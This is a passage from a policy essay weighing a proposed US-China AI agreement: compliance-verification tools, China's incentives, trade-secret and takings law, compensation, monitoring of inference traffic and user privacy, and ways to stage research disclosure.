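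IFP wants the government to build the tools to check compliance with an agreement, but does not ask it to sign anything now. If the need became urgent today, governments would have to rely on mass inspections or switch off datacentres, and "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Better equipment would let them limit only the most dangerous work. By optimistic estimates, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of checking compliance.

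IFP therefore proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropy. One of its projects would be a contest in which teams receive small computing clusters and make mock agreements with one another. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. A single rack of current AI hardware can cost more than $3 million and a good test cluster tens of millions, which is very little compared with what the industry spends. IFP cites as a precedent Project Vela, the American programme to detect Soviet nuclear tests under the partial test ban of 1963.

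Working equipment would remove one of the best excuses for refusing a treaty, as someone who shares R Street's fears could object. But without it, a president who wanted a narrow limit in an emergency could not get one. Preparing the equipment seems the better choice, since it discloses nothing until a government agrees to install it.

### Why China might sign, or refuse

The argument for China signing is that a country that expects to lose a race should prefer an enforced tie. In Plan A's scenario, the United States leads in both models and compute in 2029, and its greater compute would widen the lead. Open research would also give Chinese companies the leading American methods without espionage.

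*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Beijing probably does not see itself as losing. China leads in batteries, solar panels, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. The paper puts the American lead in AI at perhaps eight months. It leaves open whether that lead will last, whether it would bring dominance, and whether Chinese leaders would believe so even if it were true. All three would have to hold before a rising and confident power accepted one of the most invasive agreements in history.

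Some Chinese commentary has that confidence. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on the news site ifeng, 佘 (2026) admits that Chinese developers had a bleak two months while American companies released one flagship after another. But 佘 also says that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, had cut the lag from more than a year to about four months, and declares of K3.1 Pro that "China is back". Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own designs. K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had tightened their defences, which 佘 treats as proof that Chinese progress does not depend on distillation. This is weaker evidence than 佘 suggests, since data collected earlier would still be useful. A technology columnist also does not speak for the leadership, which may be more worried in private.

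Kokotajlo, replying to the critic, concedes that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, or if it did not realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He adds that the United States would then have more reason to want one. Both countries might therefore want an agreement only while each thought it could lose. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

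China would also have secrets to lose. Sheehan writes that its early AI rules were meant to stop the technology from disrupting existing controls on information. If training code and prompts were public, foreigners and Chinese citizens could study how developers made their models comply with those controls. Many Chinese companies already publish their models' weights, but weights show this much less clearly.

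In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) found that the two governments also disagree about the United Nations' role in overseeing AI and the values that rules should reflect. A body run by the two countries would not settle either disagreement.

### Safety in parallel

Sheehan's proposal of "AI safety in parallel" would require much less disclosure than any of these arrangements. The two countries would exchange only warnings and some testing methods. He gives the example of a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt. If technical details seemed too risky to share, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing.

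Both countries would contribute to the exchange. American researchers have more experience with the safety of frontier models, while China has spent four years building a system of compulsory registration, testing and technical standards. Sheehan thinks the United States should learn from parts of that system without copying its censorship.

Sheehan's approach would not require either side to open a laboratory or give up its lead, but it would leave them unable to catch each other cheating. He accepts that it may prove insufficient. If China offers more work on safety only in return for looser American chip controls, he thinks the United States should refuse, because a half-hearted concession will not make anyone's models safe.

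### Trade secrets and the law

A trade secret has legal protection only while it is secret. Under total research transparency, a company would lose that protection for a method once the method left the research campus. It would keep its weights, chips, customers and much of its data. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers might gain an advantage by training directly on feedback from users. Published code would not give that advantage to a rival with few users. Companies that lead mainly because of their algorithms would lose the most. Companies further behind would gain more than they gave away, so the industry would probably not be united against the plan.

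AI companies used to publish far more. IFP says that OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training recipe and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published research in 2022 on how compute and data affect a model's abilities. Current American law requires little such disclosure. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act make frontier developers publish their frameworks for managing risk, but neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose July's breakout. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced that month, would also require confidential reports to the Commerce Department and set a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents. IFP wants companies to publish more about the science of AI voluntarily, and would reserve legal mandates for information about risk.

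Forcing American companies to publish their research would raise a constitutional question, because the government may not take private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had given regulators test data in order to sell pesticides. Disclosure could be a taking if the law had promised confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data, but not if the law had warned that officials might disclose it, because Monsanto had then accepted disclosure as a condition of getting a licence.

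A government could try the same approach by making publication a condition of training frontier models. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to apply *Monsanto*'s reasoning to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special government benefit. Judges would have to decide whether training a frontier model is more like selling a pesticide or selling raisins. The danger of the product favours the pesticide comparison. A company would still have a much stronger claim over methods it developed before the law changed than over later ones.

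Companies could also argue that compulsory publication violates their freedom of speech. American export rules could hinder foreign auditors, because the rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export. They generally exempt published information, so publishing a method could be legally simpler than showing it to a Chinese inspector. In China, the Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in the country to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A treaty and new laws in both countries could remove most of these obstacles, but Congress would have to vote for them.

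### Who would be compensated

The payment Plan A proposes would go to citizens and would not compensate companies for lost secrets. According to Rodriguez and Cox, governments would cap the growth of compute and let companies trade permits, and the proceeds would fund a dividend for the public. Households would need the money because, in the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. IFP comes closer to compensating companies by proposing that official guidelines for pacing include plans to keep AI companies commercially viable, though it does not suggest buying their methods.

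Pesticide law offers a possible model for compensating developers who publish their methods. It gives a company ten years' exclusive use of certain test data, and for some years afterwards competitors that rely on the data have to pay. If they cannot agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it. An AI agreement could similarly charge any developer that used a published method. Such a charge is normally hard to collect because nobody can see which methods a rival uses, but on a monitored campus the rival's code would be on record. Hidden projects would still pay nothing. A major method would also build on many smaller ones, whose inventors would all want a share.

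### Monitoring what users ask

The strongest objection on behalf of users is to the monitoring of inference rather than research. Plan A would put nearly all inference in monitored datacentres and ban new advanced open-weight models, so people could not avoid monitoring by running a new frontier model at home. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that by then people would use AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. A government that could read the traffic could watch most of economic and private life. The critic compares this to giving the state access to every file on your computer.

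Some services already promise *zero data retention*, meaning the provider keeps neither the question nor the answer after processing the request. Plan A would allow this, but only up to a worldwide ceiling. A second ceiling covers "probabilistic" zero retention, which presumably means that each conversation has some chance of being kept. The table compares the ceilings, as the critic describes them, with the 200 million H100-equivalents in Plan A's scenario at the start of 2029, and with a stock 100 times as large.

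| Treatment of conversations | Ceiling in H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Share of 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero retention, for consumers | 100,000 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| Probabilistic zero retention | 100 million | 50% | 0.5% |
| No promise of zero retention | 100 billion | The rest | The rest |

If the ceilings stayed fixed, the protection would be fairly broad at first and then shrink to almost nothing as the number of chips grew. True zero retention would cover very little from the start.

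Keeping some records can help detect serious risks. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that some of these risks may become visible only across several interactions, while existing safeguards for customers with zero retention assess each interaction separately. The company is testing a system that would assess interactions together while keeping its promise of zero retention. If it works, governments would have less justification for a low ceiling.

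Users' privacy would also depend on how the monitoring is designed. In Cankaya's scheme, the foreign verifier receives only hashes and the datacentre's owner keeps the traffic, so the Chinese government would not automatically see what Americans typed. But the American government could order an American company to hand over the stored traffic, and the Chinese government could do the same in China. The greatest risk to users' privacy would come from their own government, and the other government would have little reason to protect them.

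Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers a broader version of the charge by comparing Plan A's chip rules to those for controlled medicines, whose makers and sellers register with the government and accept inspections. This is a good answer about chips, but it doesn't address the privacy of conversations, since pharmacy inspectors don't learn what patients tell their doctors.

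Kokotajlo replies to the critic of *AI 2040* that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, though not under Plan S, the halt. He says most of them would leave frontier AI to fewer companies in fewer countries, and the public would see less of how it is trained. He also says that Plan A would still work fairly well with far more zero-retention inference and without the ban on open weights. This is a substantial concession, because it means the low ceilings are not essential to the agreement.

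Plan A has an elaborate threat to stop either government from breaking the limits on AI, but nothing comparable to stop one from reading its citizens' conversations. Another participant in the discussion asks why China would agree to Plan A when it could have the same plan without the privacy protections. Kokotajlo accepts that the two governments might slide into a more authoritarian version, and answers that other plans run the same risk. They may, but Plan A would first route nearly all advanced AI through monitored buildings, which few other plans would do.

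### Evening out the losses

The simplest way to protect the leader would be to delay publication. Suppose China is four months behind in methods and all research becomes public four months late. Chinese developers would read about a method at roughly the time they would have caught up anyway, and would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. The delay would also reward companies at no cost to taxpayers. If a method earned its inventor $100 million for every month that rivals lacked it, four more months would be worth $400 million.

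Auditors would have to see everything immediately, because a forbidden training run could finish in four months. Outside experts would join the debate late, so the rules would lose much of the benefit that openness is supposed to bring. The delay could be shorter if the agreement slowed research, because a few months would then matter less to everyone.

The governments could also open research in stages, starting with what the other side already knows. IFP believes that leading companies in both countries understand most general technical measures of how AI improves, so publishing them would hardly change the balance. IFP would keep secret recent breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. The first stage might cover these general measures and safety incidents, the second might cover methods that both countries' auditors had found in use on both sides, and the last might cover everything else.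 Each government could stop if the other fell behind on its disclosures. Announcing the timetable early would also help in American courts, because companies could not claim that anyone had promised to keep their later work secret. But both governments might stop before the last stage, which contains the new methods that regulators most need outsiders to examine.

Under reciprocal disclosure, the side with better methods would give more than it got, even if each side opened one laboratory or published one training run. Washington could ask for chips to make up the difference. If methods improve threefold a year, China's share of working compute in Plan A's figures for 2040 would have to fall from 20% to somewhere between 10% and 15% to offset a US lead of three to eight months. Beijing might well see that as accepting permanent second place, especially if it expected to catch up without an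 agreement.

None of these adjustments would restore anything that users would give up. The governments could help users most by raising the limit on how much inference they can run without data retention, and this would not reduce either government's lead.
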